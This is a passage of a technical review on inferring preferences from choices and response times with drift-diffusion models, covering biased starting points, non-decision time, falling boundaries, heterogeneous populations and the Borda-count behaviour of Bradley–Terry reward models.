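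Maximum likelihood is a workable way to estimate preferences when the starting point is random, but it requires an additional assumption about the shape of the starting-point distribution, which is hard to check with the data. The choice-to-time ratio does not require this assumption.

### Why the ratio still gives the drift

Proposition 2 of *A General Framework* states that the choice-to-time ratio in the extended DDM is still v/b. The stopped-evidence argument proves this with one extra term. At the moment of choice the evidence is bz, and it is also the start plus the drift and the noise accumulated since:

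b·z = ζ + v·T + B(T).

For any given start, the noise at the moment of choice averages zero, by Wald's identity. Taking averages over all trials gives

b·E[z] = E[ζ] + v·E[T].

If the start averages zero, then b·E[z] = v·E[T], and the ratio is v/b. Nothing else about the distribution of starts matters.

To prove the result, Echenique and colleagues first fix the starting point ζ. A textbook formula then gives the mean decision time as (b·E[z | ζ] − ζ)/v, where E[z | ζ] is the mean choice from that start. Averaging over ζ removes the −ζ/v term. Their proof divides by v, so it does not cover indifference (v = 0), but the stopped-evidence version does.

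In the example, the person chooses the first option 80.6% of the time, so the mean choice is 0.612. The mean decision time is also 0.612 seconds, so the ratio is 1, which equals v/b and confirms the result. With a fixed start at zero, both averages would be 0.762. The random start lowers them by the same proportion.

The starting point must average zero for each pair separately, but its distribution can otherwise differ between pairs. The quadratic loss then still has its minimum at the true ratios, so the normal equations recover w/b. An analyst who wrongly assumes a fixed starting point and maximises the basic model's likelihood gets the same estimate, which converges to the true w/b.

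### The bias in estimates from choices alone

A random starting point makes choices less consistent, so the choice-only estimate understates the strength of the preference. In the example, an analyst who knows that b = 1 and uses logistic regression gets a drift of ½·log(0.806/0.194) = 0.71 instead of 1. Starting near the wrong boundary adds more errors than starting near the right one removes, because errors from a central start are already uncommon.

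The error also grows with the strength of the preference. With the same starting points, logistic regression understates the drift by 25% near indifference, 29% at a drift of 1 and 35% at a drift of 2, so multiplying all the estimates by one constant would not correct them.

This also invalidates the method for finding b by combining the ratio with the choice-only estimate. In the example, the ratio is 1 and half the log-odds is 0.71, so the method gives √0.71 = 0.84 for both the drift and the boundary, when both are actually 1. The analyst could not detect this error from the pair's choice share and mean time alone.

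Several pairs with different drifts can supply b in another way. For each pair, the residual z − (v/b)·T equals (ζ + B(T))/b, and its mean square is

(E[T] + Var(ζ)) / b².

If the boundary and the variance of the start are the same for all pairs, this mean squared residual rises linearly with the mean decision time, with slope 1/b². In the example, pairs with drifts of 0, 1 and 2 have mean times of 0.75, 0.61 and 0.43 seconds and mean squared residuals of 1.00, 0.86 and 0.68. The slope is 1, so b = 1, and the intercept gives the variance of the start, 0.25. These averages are noisy in real samples, and the mean times cover a narrow range, so the method needs a lot of data.

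### The loss of precision

The ratio remains correct on average, but a random start makes it less precise. Take b as known, so that the estimated drift is b·Σz/Σt. Its error is approximately the sum of b·z − v·t over the trials, divided by the total time. For one trial, b·z − v·T equals ζ + B(T), which has variance Var(ζ) + E[T]. With n trials, the variance of the estimated drift is therefore about

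(E[T] + Var(ζ)) / (n·E[T]²).

With a fixed start, the variance is 1/(n·E[T]), the value from Fisher information. A random start increases the variance because it adds Var(ζ) to the numerator and shortens the average decision. In the example, n times the variance is 0.862/0.612² = 2.30, compared with 1.31 for a start fixed at zero. After 100 trials, the standard error of the drift is 0.152 instead of 0.115.

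The usual formula for the standard error, 1 divided by the square root of the total decision time, gives 0.128 here, which is 16% too small. An analyst can avoid this underestimate by replacing E[T] + Var(ζ) with the average of (b·z − v̂·t)² in the data.

An analyst who knew the exact distribution of starting points could get a slightly more precise estimate with maximum likelihood. Numerical integration of the second derivative above gives a variance of 2.11 for maximum likelihood, compared with 2.30 for the ratio, so the ratio requires about 9% more trials for the same precision. At least in this example, that is a small increase for an estimator that doesn't require knowing the distribution.

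A random start also changes which pairs deserve the most weight. Equal weights are best in the basic DDM, but here the best weight for a pair is

E[T] / (E[T] + Var(ζ)),

which favours slow pairs. With Var(ζ) = 0.25, a pair with a mean time of 0.75 seconds should get a weight of 0.75 and one with a mean time of 0.25 seconds a weight of 0.5. When the variance of the start is large compared with the mean times, these weights become roughly proportional to the mean time, as in the orthogonal loss of Sawarni and colleagues.

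### When the start leans toward one option

The mean of the starting point matters much more than its variance. Boehm and colleagues describe the start as a bias toward one response that exists before the decision begins. If its mean is m instead of zero, the same averages give

E[z]/E[T] = v/b + m/(b·E[T]).

The second term is an error that does not shrink as the number of trials grows. The error is larger when preferences are strong, because people then choose quickly and E[T], which is in the denominator, is small. The table shows the error for b = 1 and a starting point fixed at +0.2, a fifth of the way to the first option's boundary.

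| Drift | Mean choice | Mean time (seconds) | Ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.919 | 0.560 | −1.64 | 0.36 |
| −1 | −0.626 | 0.826 | −0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.852 | 0.652 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.392 | 2.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

At a drift of 4, the evidence runs almost straight to the boundary and has only 0.8 units to travel, so the person answers 20% sooner than if the evidence had started at zero, and the ratio is 25% too high. When the person has a strong preference against the favoured option, the evidence has 1.2 units to travel, so the ratio is too small in magnitude.

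#### Leaning toward a side

Some people tend to press the left key. If the first option always appears on the left, its estimated value will be too high. Experimenters prevent this by counterbalancing, which means showing each option on the left in half the trials. A lean toward the left key then favours each option in half the trials, so it averages zero relative to the options.

The example with starts at +0.5 and −0.5 describes this situation. A person who always starts half a unit closer to the left boundary, and who sees the better option on a random side, chooses the better option 80.6% of the time. The ratio still gives the correct drift, but logistic regression on the pooled choices gives 0.71, so counterbalancing alone does not make an estimate that uses only choices correct.

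The analyst has to pool trials with the better option on the left and trials with it on the right before dividing mean choice by mean time. With a drift of 1, b = 1 and a starting point shifted 0.2 toward the left, the ratio is 1.31 when the better option is on the left and 0.76 when it is on the right. These ratios average 1.03, while the pooled mean choice divided by the pooled mean time is exactly 1, the true ratio of drift to b.

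Balancing the sides exactly for each pair is better than tossing a coin on every trial. With exact balance, the starting points of a person who leans toward one side by a constant amount sum to zero in the sample itself, so Var(ζ) drops out of the variance. In the example, this reduces n times the variance from 2.30 to 1.63.

#### Leaning toward an option

Counterbalancing does not help when a person leans toward an option rather than a side of the screen. A person may begin each decision inclined toward the preselected default, a familiar brand or the money they could have today. That inclination stays with the option when it switches sides, so it has the same sign on every trial.

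In the money experiment, a starting lean of 0.2 toward the immediate payment would bias the estimates for the person with weights of 0.5 per dollar and −0.04 per day and b = 1. When the choice is between seven dollars today and ten in thirty days, the true drift is −0.3 but the ratio is −0.09, so the person looks almost indifferent. With nine dollars today instead of seven, the true drift is 0.7 and the ratio is 0.96. An analyst who fits the two weights to these ratios gets 0.53 per dollar and −0.050 per day. The estimated price of waiting is then 9.4 cents a day instead of eight, which makes the person look more impatient than their true weights imply.

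Whether people have such leans depends on the task. In the refit with HSSM, the estimated starting points of the 14 participants were between 48% and 50% of the way from the lower boundary to the upper, so none was more than 0.04b from the middle. This suggests that leans are small in similar laboratory tasks, but it is little evidence about choices on a web page with a preselected option.

If the lean is the same for every pair, an analyst can estimate it along with the weights. Let c = m/b and u = w/b. For each pair, the mean choice equals c plus the true ratio times the mean decision time, so the normal equations become

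Σ x·(z − c − t·x·u) = 0
Σ (z − c − t·x·u) = 0.

For example, suppose each option has one feature, and the pairs in the table with drifts of 1 and 2 have feature differences of 1 and 2, respectively. The table then gives 0.852 = c + 0.652u and 0.984 = c + 0.784u, which yield the correct values, u = 1 and c = 0.2. One pair would not be enough, because one equation cannot determine both c and u.

This correction is harder when the person also values an option's label for its own sake, such as getting extra utility from being paid today, whatever the amount. This extra utility would add a constant to every drift, and therefore a constant to every ratio, whereas a lean in the starting point raises the ratio most for pairs the person decides quickly. Data from enough different pairs can separate the two in principle, but the equations above cannot, because a feature equal to 1 for every pair makes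 the second equation a copy of one of the first. The analyst needs another equation, such as one that weights each trial by the pair's predicted mean time, and has to assume that the default attracts the person equally strongly in every pair.

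## Non-decision time and boundaries that move

The choice-to-time ratio requires decision times, but recorded response times also include non-decision time, spent on reading and pressing a key. Suppose this delay lasts a seconds on every trial. The mean recorded time is then E[T] + a, and the ratio that an analyst computes is

E[z] / (E[T] + a) = (v/b) · E[T] / (E[T] + a).

The last factor is below 1, so the delay makes preferences look weaker than they are. The factor is smaller for pairs with a strong preference, because people decide those quickly and a fixed delay makes up more of a quick response. The delay therefore changes the relative sizes of the estimates as well as their scale. The table shows the effect for b = 1 and a delay of 0.3 seconds.

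| Drift v | Mean decision time (seconds) | True ratio | Recorded ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.58 | 47% |

The strongest of these preferences is 15 times as strong as the weakest, but its recorded ratio is only about 10 times as large. Every response takes at least a = 0.3 seconds, so the recorded ratio cannot exceed 1/a, or about 3.3 choices per second.

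The recorded ratio still rises with the drift, so a constant delay does not change which of two preferences looks stronger. But the ratios are no longer additive. Suppose the drift is 1 for coffee over tea and 2 for tea over water, and therefore 3 for coffee over water. The recorded ratios are 0.72, 1.23 and 1.58, but the first two sum to 1.95. An analyst who ignored the delay might conclude that no utility function fits this person.

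Non-decision time can also distort trade-offs between features. For the person with weights of 0.5 per dollar and −0.04 per day, the true price of waiting is eight cents a day. If the analyst learns the value of money from pairs that differ by six dollars (drift 3) and the value of time from pairs that differ by five days (drift −0.2), the raw response times give a price of 11.7 cents. The distortion nearly disappears when the preferences are about equally strong. If the pairs are seven or nine dollars today against ten dollars in thirty days, non-decision time shrinks both ratios by about a quarter, and the estimated price is still 8.0 cents.

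### Estimating the delay

An analyst who knows the delay can subtract it from every response time. The fastest response time is an upper limit on a constant delay, but a poor estimate of it. With b = 1.5, v = 0.8 and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the fastest of 100 responses typically takes about 0.54 seconds. Subtracting 0.54 seconds from every response time gives a ratio of about 0.63 instead of the true 0.533.

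In 2007 Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Raoul Grasman introduced EZ-diffusion, a method that calculates the drift, the boundary and the delay from the share of correct responses and the mean and variance of the response times. For preferences, the share choosing the more popular option replaces the share of correct responses. The variance is useful because a constant delay raises the mean but leaves the variance unchanged.

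Let P be the share choosing the more popular option, M the mean response time and V the variance. With unit noise, the steps are:

1. Compute k = ½·log(P/(1 − P)), which equals bv.
2. The variance of the decision time is k·(tanh k − k·sech² k)/v⁴. Set this equal to V and solve for the drift: v = [k·(tanh k − k·sech² k)/V]^(1/4).
3. Divide to get the boundary, b = k/v.
4. Compute the mean decision time, b·tanh(k)/v, and subtract it from M to get the delay.

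In the example, the analyst observes P = 91.7%, M = 1.863 seconds and V = 1.370 seconds squared. Step 1 gives k = 1.20. In step 2, the numerator is 0.561, so v is the fourth root of 0.561/1.370, which is 0.80. Step 3 gives b = 1.50. The mean decision time is then 1.56 seconds, which leaves a delay of 0.30 seconds.

*The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator, carries out these steps and reports the distance between the two boundaries, which is 2b. It includes a warning that converting a variance from milliseconds squared to seconds squared requires dividing by a million, not a thousand. In the example, dividing by a thousand would make the drift 5.6 times too small and the delay about −48 seconds.

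The variance is sensitive to outliers. If the person looks away for ten seconds during one of 100 trials, the variance rises to about 2.36. The estimated drift falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and the estimated delay becomes −0.09 seconds, which is impossible.

EZ-diffusion also needs some variation in the choices, because k is infinite when P = 1. A common fix replaces P with 1 − 1/(2n) for n trials, but the estimate then depends on this substitution. For a person with b = 1 and v = 3 who makes 20 identical choices, the method gives a drift of about 2.5, even if the sample variance of the response times equals the true variance.

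Using several pairs can reveal a common delay without the variance or the log-odds. Write R for the recorded time and u for w/b. If the drift is linear in the features, each pair satisfies

E[z] = (x·u)·(E[R] − a).

Suppose two pairs have feature differences of 1 and 3 and drifts of 1 and 3, with b = 1. Their average choices and response times give 0.762 = u·(1.062 − a) and 0.995 = 3u·(0.632 − a), so u = 1 and a = 0.3. This method assumes that utility is linear. If a second dollar adds less utility than the first, strong preferences will look compressed even without a delay, and the estimate of a will be too large. The analyst also cannot estimate a by adding it as a parameter to the quadratic loss of Echenique and colleagues, because a larger a always makes that loss smaller.

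### When the delay does little harm

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that non-decision time is known and constant for each person, but also tests a version of its method that uses raw response times, without subtracting non-decision time. The test simulated participants using DDMs fitted to three food-choice experiments, which had 42, 31 and 39 participants and average fitted non-decision times of 0.75, 0.37 and 0.64 seconds. An algorithm collected choices from each simulated participant for a fixed number of seconds, gradually discarding less promising options, and then selected the option it estimated to be best. It selected the wrong option about as often with raw response times as with decision times.

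This is good evidence that an unknown delay matters little for finding a person's favourite option. In one of the three experiments, though, the result was almost guaranteed, because participants compared every snack with the same reference snack and the model gave each snack its own utility. Each snack's estimated utility was therefore its own ratio, and a constant delay does not change the order of the ratios. The test also does not measure errors in the strength of preferences, which the delay affects most. Finally, the simulated participants had constant delays, which real participants may not.

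### Does the orthogonal loss remove the error?

Sawarni and colleagues claim that their orthogonal loss is only second-order sensitive to an error in the assumed delay. According to their Corollary A.2, if the assumed delay is wrong by at most ε, the squared error in the drift is of order ε^(4/(1+α)), plus a term that vanishes as the data grow, where α depends on the class of drift functions. In the best case, α = 0, the delay contributes an error of order ε² to the drift, so halving the error in the delay would cut that contribution to a quarter.

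A single pair is enough to show that the corollary is false. Let b = 1, and suppose the analyst subtracts e seconds too little, so that each supposed decision time is T + e. The fitted mean time m̂ then approaches E[T] + e. The correction in the orthogonal loss depends on the difference between the supposed decision time and m̂, which averages zero. The loss is therefore smallest at

E[z] / (E[T] + e) = v·E[T] / (E[T] + e) ≈ v·(1 − e/E[T]).

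The error is proportional to e, so it is first-order. With a true drift of 1, the estimates are:

| Error in the delay, e (seconds) | Estimated drift | Error in the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Halving e roughly halves the error. The quadratic loss gives exactly the same estimates for this pair, so the orthogonal loss provides no extra protection.

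The correction cannot account for the shift, because the shift cancels from the difference between the time and m̂. The proof mistakenly relies on this cancellation for protection. The correction compares m̂ with the observed times, so it can repair an error in m̂ only if those times are right. Calculating m̂ from the choices makes m̂ right but leaves the times wrong, and an e of 0.1 then gives a drift of 0.87. Neyman orthogonality does not help, because it protects against errors in the functions that the analyst estimates first, and here the error is in the data.

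The latest available version of the paper, from October 2025, still contains the corollary and repeats the claim in the main text. The orthogonal loss does have a slight advantage with many pairs, because it counts slow pairs more heavily, and the delay affects those less. Suppose the pairs have drifts of 1 and 3, the true weight is 1, and the analyst ignores a delay of 0.3 seconds. The orthogonal loss then estimates the weight as 0.57, and the quadratic loss estimates it as 0.56.

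### Delays that depend on the options

Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant in tasks with pictures, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. If it differs between pairs of options, it can distort the inferred preferences much more than a constant delay would, because it can change which preferences look stronger.

Suppose a person reads two chatbot answers at four words per second and then compares them, with b = 1 and a drift of 1. The decision takes 0.76 seconds on average. If the answers together contain 40 words, reading them takes 10 seconds and the recorded ratio is 0.071. If they contain 160 words, reading takes 40 seconds and the ratio is 0.019. The preference is equally strong in both cases, but it looks nearly four times as strong when the answers are shorter, so a reward model trained on these ratios would learn mostly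 about length.

Subtracting an estimated reading time requires a very precise estimate. A 10% error in the estimate for the longer pair is four seconds, more than five times the decision time. EZ-diffusion can estimate a separate delay for each pair, but only if people judge the same pair many times. Even then, variation in reading time between trials inflates the response-time variance that the method uses.

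People may also start comparing the answers while they are still reading. If they stop reading early because one answer is obviously bad, the reading time carries information about the strength of the preference. The DDM treats the delay and the decision as separate stages, so subtracting a delay is hard to justify when the two overlap.

If the delay varies randomly from trial to trial but has the same mean for every pair, only that mean affects the limit of the ratio. Estimating it from data on many anonymous people requires a different method, described in the next section.

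### Boundaries that fall over time

Even if decision times are measured perfectly, the ratio can be wrong when the boundary changes during the decision. *Testing the drift-diffusion model* explains that a constant boundary is optimal when the noise and the cost of time are constant and the drift has only two possible values, one for each correct answer. The person then knows how hard the problem is but not which answer is right. When the difficulty is unknown, the best boundary usually changes. Someone who has compared two snacks for several seconds without reaching a boundary has learned that the snacks are probably about equally good. Further thought is then worth less, so settling for less evidence can make sense. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* models such a person.

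Write b(t) for the boundary at time t. The evidence at the moment of choice is now b(T)·z instead of b·z. The stopped-evidence argument still applies to a boundary that is never above some fixed level, and it gives

E[b(T)·z] = v·E[T].

The probability of each choice now depends on the decision time. The mirror-image argument for a constant boundary still works at each moment. A path that ends at +b(t) is exp(2v·b(t)) times as likely as its mirror image, so

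P(z = +1 given t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v·b(t))).

For example, let b(t) = √(4 − t), a boundary that starts at 2 and reaches zero after four seconds. A person with a drift of 1 picks the better option in 98% of choices made at half a second and 88% of those made at three seconds.

Choice and time are no longer independent, and the choice-to-time ratio is now

E[z] / E[T] = v·E[z] / E[b(T)·z].

This is the drift divided by an average of the boundary at the moments of choice. A person with a strong preference usually decides early, when the boundary is still high, so the ratio compresses strong preferences. With the boundary √(4 − t), the results are:

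| Drift v | Average boundary | Ratio divided by drift |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.54 |

A drift of 3 therefore looks about 20% weaker, relative to a drift near zero, than it is. The quadratic loss does not correct this because it recovers the ratio, which is no longer proportional to the drift.

If the analyst knows the boundary, replacing z with b(t)·z in the normal equations gives the right weights, which are also the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the boundary is unknown, the analyst can estimate its shape from the choices. For a linear drift, the log-odds of a choice at time t are 2b(t)·(x·w), so the coefficients of separate logistic regressions for each range of decision times will shrink in proportion to the boundary. The regressions need to include the features of each pair, because otherwise a mix of easy and hard pairs can look like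 a falling boundary.

### The revealed drift

For one pair, the analyst can recover the drift without knowing the boundary. Write p(t) for the probability of choosing the first option when the decision takes t seconds. Rearranging the formula for this probability gives

b(t) = log(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) / (2v).

The mean choice at time t is 2p(t) − 1. Substituting both into E[b(T)·z] = v·E[T] and solving for v gives

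v = √( E[(2p(T) − 1)·log(p(T)/(1 − p(T)))] / (2·E[T]) ),

where the first option is the one the person chooses more often. This is the revealed drift that Fudenberg and colleagues define in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*. They write the numerator as the average of p·log(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/p), which they call the choice imbalance. Since the second logarithm is the negative of the first, the two formulas agree.

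Estimating p(t) at every moment takes a lot of data. A shortcut is to use the overall choice share, as if the boundary were constant. This never overstates the drift, because the choice imbalance is a convex function of p, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average p. In the example with a falling boundary, the shortcut gives 97% of the true drift, both when the drift is 1 and near indifference. It works well here because it combines the ratio, where the falling boundary compresses strong preferences, with the log-odds, where it exaggerates them, so the errors partly offset each other.

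The revealed drift is also less sensitive to a delay, because the mean time is under a square root in its formula. With b = 1 and an ignored delay of 0.3 seconds, it underestimates a drift of 3 by 28% instead of 47%. But, like the choice-only estimate, it is infinite when all the choices agree.

### Testing whether any boundary fits

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the DDM cannot fit every dataset, even with a flexible boundary. The data fit some version of the DDM with nonzero drift only if the revealed boundary is never negative and the decision times have the distribution that the revealed drift and boundary imply.

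Their test first estimates p(t) by regressing the choices on flexible functions of the decision time. It uses this estimate to calculate the revealed drift and boundary, then simulates many decisions with them. It compares the shares of real and simulated decision times that fall in each of several intervals, and rejects the model if the differences are too large to be due to chance. It need not compare the choices separately, because the revealed boundary reproduces the estimated choice probabilities exactly.

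Fudenberg and colleagues tried the test on simulated data for one pair. The table shows how often it rejected the DDM when the intended rate of false rejections was 5%. The data in the last column came from a Poisson model, in which decision times follow an exponential distribution. The test should reject the DDM for these data, even though the Poisson model has the same choice probability and mean decision time as a DDM with v = 0.5 and b = 1.

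| Allowed shape of p(t) | Constant boundary, 250 trials | Constant boundary, 1,000 trials | Falling boundary, 1,000 trials | Poisson model, 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.0% | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight line | 6.0% | 6.0% | 14.0% | 98.0% |
| One change of slope | 13.6% | 6.0% | 10.4% | 69.6% |
| Two changes of slope | 16.8% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 28.2% |

If the analyst allows only a constant p(t), the test always rejects a DDM with a falling boundary. Allowing p(t) to change slope twice reduces these false rejections but makes the test much worse at detecting the Poisson model. With the most flexible shape, the test fails to detect the Poisson model 72% of the time, even with 1,000 trials, although Fudenberg and colleagues describe its power against this model as good.

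Few preference datasets repeat one pair hundreds of times, and people who answer the same question that often may start to remember their answers instead of comparing the options again.

The test also fails when the person is indifferent. The choices are then split evenly at every moment, whatever the boundary, so its shape can't be inferred from them. It is an open mathematical problem whether the distribution of decision times alone determines the boundary in this case. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest first checking that the estimated drift is clearly different from zero.

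The proof that the data determine the drift and boundary still holds with a constant non-decision time if the boundary is treated as infinite until that time ends. The statistical theory behind the test requires a bounded boundary, so it does not cover this case. Fudenberg and colleagues conjecture that if non-decision time varies randomly, the data cannot determine its distribution unless the analyst restricts the shape of the boundary.

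## Groups of people with different preferences

The previous sections assumed that the drift is the same for every response to a given pair of options. In most preference datasets, many people answer only a few times each, and they disagree. The drift for a pair, which we call V, then varies from person to person and may also vary between one person's trials.

For people with a given drift, the stopped-evidence argument still gives b·E[z | V] = V·E[T | V]. Averaging both sides over everyone gives b·E[z] = E[V·T], and therefore

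E[z]/E[T] = E[V·T] / (b·E[T]).

For a group, the choice-to-time ratio is the average drift, weighted by response time and divided by b. People with strong preferences decide quickly, so they count for less than people who are nearly indifferent.

Suppose b = 1, and 80% of people have a drift of −0.5 while 20% have a drift of +3.

| Group | Drift | Mean choice | Mean time (seconds) | Share of all deciding time |
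|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | −0.5 | −0.46 | 0.92 | 92% |
| Minority (20%) | +3 | +0.995 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Everyone | +0.2 on average | −0.17 | 0.81 | 100% |

The average drift is +0.2, so the first option gives more utility on average. The ratio of mean choice to mean time is −0.17/0.81 = −0.21, which wrongly favours the second option. More data would not correct this, because mean time is always positive, so the ratio always has the same sign as the mean choice. The majority of choices determines that sign, however strong the minority's preferences are. Logistic regression on the pooled choices also gets the sign wrong, with an estimated drift of −0.17.

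The error is usually smaller for one person whose drift varies between trials. If b = 1 and the drift is 0.5 on half the trials and 1.5 on the other half, the ratio is 0.90 instead of 1.

### A weight for each response

The pooled data contain evidence of the strong minority. In the example, people who choose the first option take 0.64 seconds on average, and people who choose the second take 0.92. If everyone had the same drift, the two times would be equal. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it averages choices and times separately.

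Echenique and colleagues, in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the joint pattern. They estimate the average drift by the mean of z·w(t), where w(t) is the weight that an earlier section introduced as the correct way to score a single trial. With c_k = (2k + 1)·b, the weight is

w(t) = Σ (c_k²/t − 1)·exp(−c_k²/(2t)) / Σ (−1)^k·c_k·exp(−c_k²/(2t)),

where both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

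The proof starts from the independence of choice and time at a given drift v. Independence makes the mean of z·w(T) equal to tanh(bv) times the mean of w(T), so the weight has to satisfy

E[w(T) | v] = v / tanh(bv).

The decision time has density cosh(bv)·exp(−v²t/2)·φ(t), where φ is again the density at zero drift. Substituting this and writing s for v²/2 turns the condition into

∫ w(t)·φ(t)·exp(−st) dt = √(2s) / sinh(b√(2s)).

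As a function of s, the left side is the Laplace transform of w·φ. This transform determines w·φ completely, so only one smooth weight can work. To find it, Echenique and colleagues expand 1/sinh as a series of exponentials and invert each term with a standard formula. The result is the numerator of w(t) times a factor that also appears in φ, so dividing by φ gives w(t).

In the example, responses from the majority get an average weight of 1.08, and those from the minority get 3.01. Multiplying each group's average weight by its mean choice gives the two drifts, −0.5 and +3. Their average over the population is +0.2, the correct value. The same calculation works for any mixture of drifts, even if each person answers only once and the analyst never learns who they are.

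This generality makes the estimate less precise. In the example, z·w(T) has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the standard error after 1,000 responses is 0.075. It takes about 560 responses for an average drift of 0.2 to lie two standard errors from zero. If everyone were indifferent and b were known, the weighted average would need about 3.2 times as many responses as the ratio to reach the same precision.

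#### Very fast clicks

For short times only the k = 0 terms matter, so the weight is about b/t − 1/b, which grows without limit as t approaches zero. With b = 1, a response after 0.05 seconds gets a weight of 19, and one after 0.01 seconds gets a weight of 99.

This is harmless within the model, because only about one decision in 25,000 in the example takes less than 0.05 seconds. But real people sometimes click by accident. Adding one accidental click at 0.05 seconds to 100 genuine responses moves the estimated average drift by 0.19, which is nearly as large as the average itself, but moves the choice-to-time ratio by only about 0.01. An analyst who uses the weight therefore has to remove accidental clicks first, and the result will depend on the response-time cutoff used to remove them.

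### Estimating the boundary from the fastest responses

The weight depends on b, and the earlier methods for finding b compare choices with times at a single drift. Echenique and colleagues instead use the fastest responses, because a more distant boundary makes very quick decisions much rarer, while the drift has little effect in so short a time.

They compute L(λ), the average of exp(−λt) over all responses. When λ is large, exp(−λt) is almost zero except for the quickest responses. Averaging the formula for a single drift over the population then gives

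log L(λ) ≈ −b·√(2λ) + log(2C),

where C is the average of cosh(bV). Dividing −log L(λ) by √(2λ) gives an estimate of b that becomes exact as λ grows. Its error shrinks only like 1/√λ because of the constant log(2C), which depends on the unknown mixture of drifts.

Taking L at two values of λ removes the constant. Multiplying λ by 4 doubles √(2λ) and leaves the constant unchanged, so the two-scale estimate is

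b̂ = (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

Its error shrinks like 1/λ. In their experiments, Echenique and colleagues set λ to (log n)^(3/2) for n responses. The table shows what the two estimates would be without sampling error in the example, where the true boundary is 1.

| Responses n | λ | One scale | Two scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 51.4 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

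The two-scale estimate is much better, but it improves slowly. The proof requires λ to grow more slowly than (log n)², because otherwise too few responses are fast enough to estimate L(λ). With the chosen λ, an analyst who has 1,000 responses needs about 58,000 to halve the leading part of the remaining error.

Sampling error adds to this because, with 1,000 responses, L(4λ) depends mainly on decisions that last about 0.08 seconds, and only about seven of the 1,000 take less than 0.1 seconds. The estimated drift is also sensitive to the boundary. When people are close to indifferent, underestimating the boundary by 10% makes the estimated average drift about 20% too low.

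#### Adding a constant delay

Non-decision time distorts the two-scale estimate more than it distorts the ratio. A delay of a seconds on every trial multiplies L(λ) by exp(−aλ), which adds 3a·√(λ/2) to the estimate. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and 1,000 responses, the estimate rises from 0.97 to about 3.7, and it rises further with more responses.

A third scale removes the delay. Let F(λ) be the logarithm of the average of exp(−λ × recorded time). It is approximately a constant minus b·√(2λ) minus aλ. Evaluating F at λ, 4λ and 9λ multiplies the boundary term by 1, 2 and 3 and the delay term by 1, 4 and 9, so the analyst can separate them:

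b̂ = (2.5·F(λ) − 4·F(4λ) + 1.5·F(9λ)) / √(2λ)

â = (−0.5·F(λ) + F(4λ) − 0.5·F(9λ)) / λ.

Echenique and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true values. The analyst subtracts â from every recorded time, then applies the weight. Because â can exceed some recorded times, the method drops any trial whose remaining time is below a small cutoff, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

Without sampling error, the three-scale method at λ = 18.2 would estimate a boundary of 0.94 and a delay of 0.303 seconds for the example. But F(9λ) depends on decisions that take about 0.055 seconds, and a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none that short, so the convergence theorem is little help with a dataset of ordinary size.

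Echenique and colleagues leave random delays for future work. If delays were random, their delay estimate would approach the shortest delay instead of the mean, because the fastest responses determine it. For long chatbot answers, they suggest adding a feature for reading difficulty to the drift. This does not solve the problem of reading time, because such a feature pushes the choice toward one answer, while reading delays both choices equally.

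### What reward models learn from choices alone

With two options, pooled choices reveal only which one most responses favour. Language model developers compare many possible answers and fit one Bradley–Terry score to each. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people disagree and the developer compares all pairs equally often, these scores rank the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot.

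The reason lies in how the fit works. At the best-fitting scores, the number of wins that the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually had. For option a with score s_a, this means

Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(s_a − s_c))) = Σ P(a beats c),

where both sums run over all options c, and an option "beats" itself half the time. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every option. An option with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

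An option can win often without giving high utility on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) illustrates this with three equally common types of reader who compare summaries.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but gets the highest score. It wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others because two of the three types mildly prefer it in each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a case where the ranking by score agrees with average utility. It requires people's deviations from the average to be independent between options and to have the same distribution for each option, with mild conditions on the distribution's shape. A strong minority interest in one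 particular option violates these conditions.

The Borda ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects. In a three-answer example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the learned order of the other two. When they estimated utilities from 1,519 Pew survey questions, changing how often each answer appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of such links between machine learning and voting theory, notes that Borda can even pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

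No fitting method can recover average utility from anonymous choices in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always pick the option they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of noisy choice. Shirali and colleagues also show that a partial correction is possible if we know which two judgements came from the same person. Response times offer a way to estimate the average without knowing this.

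### What a distortion of one means

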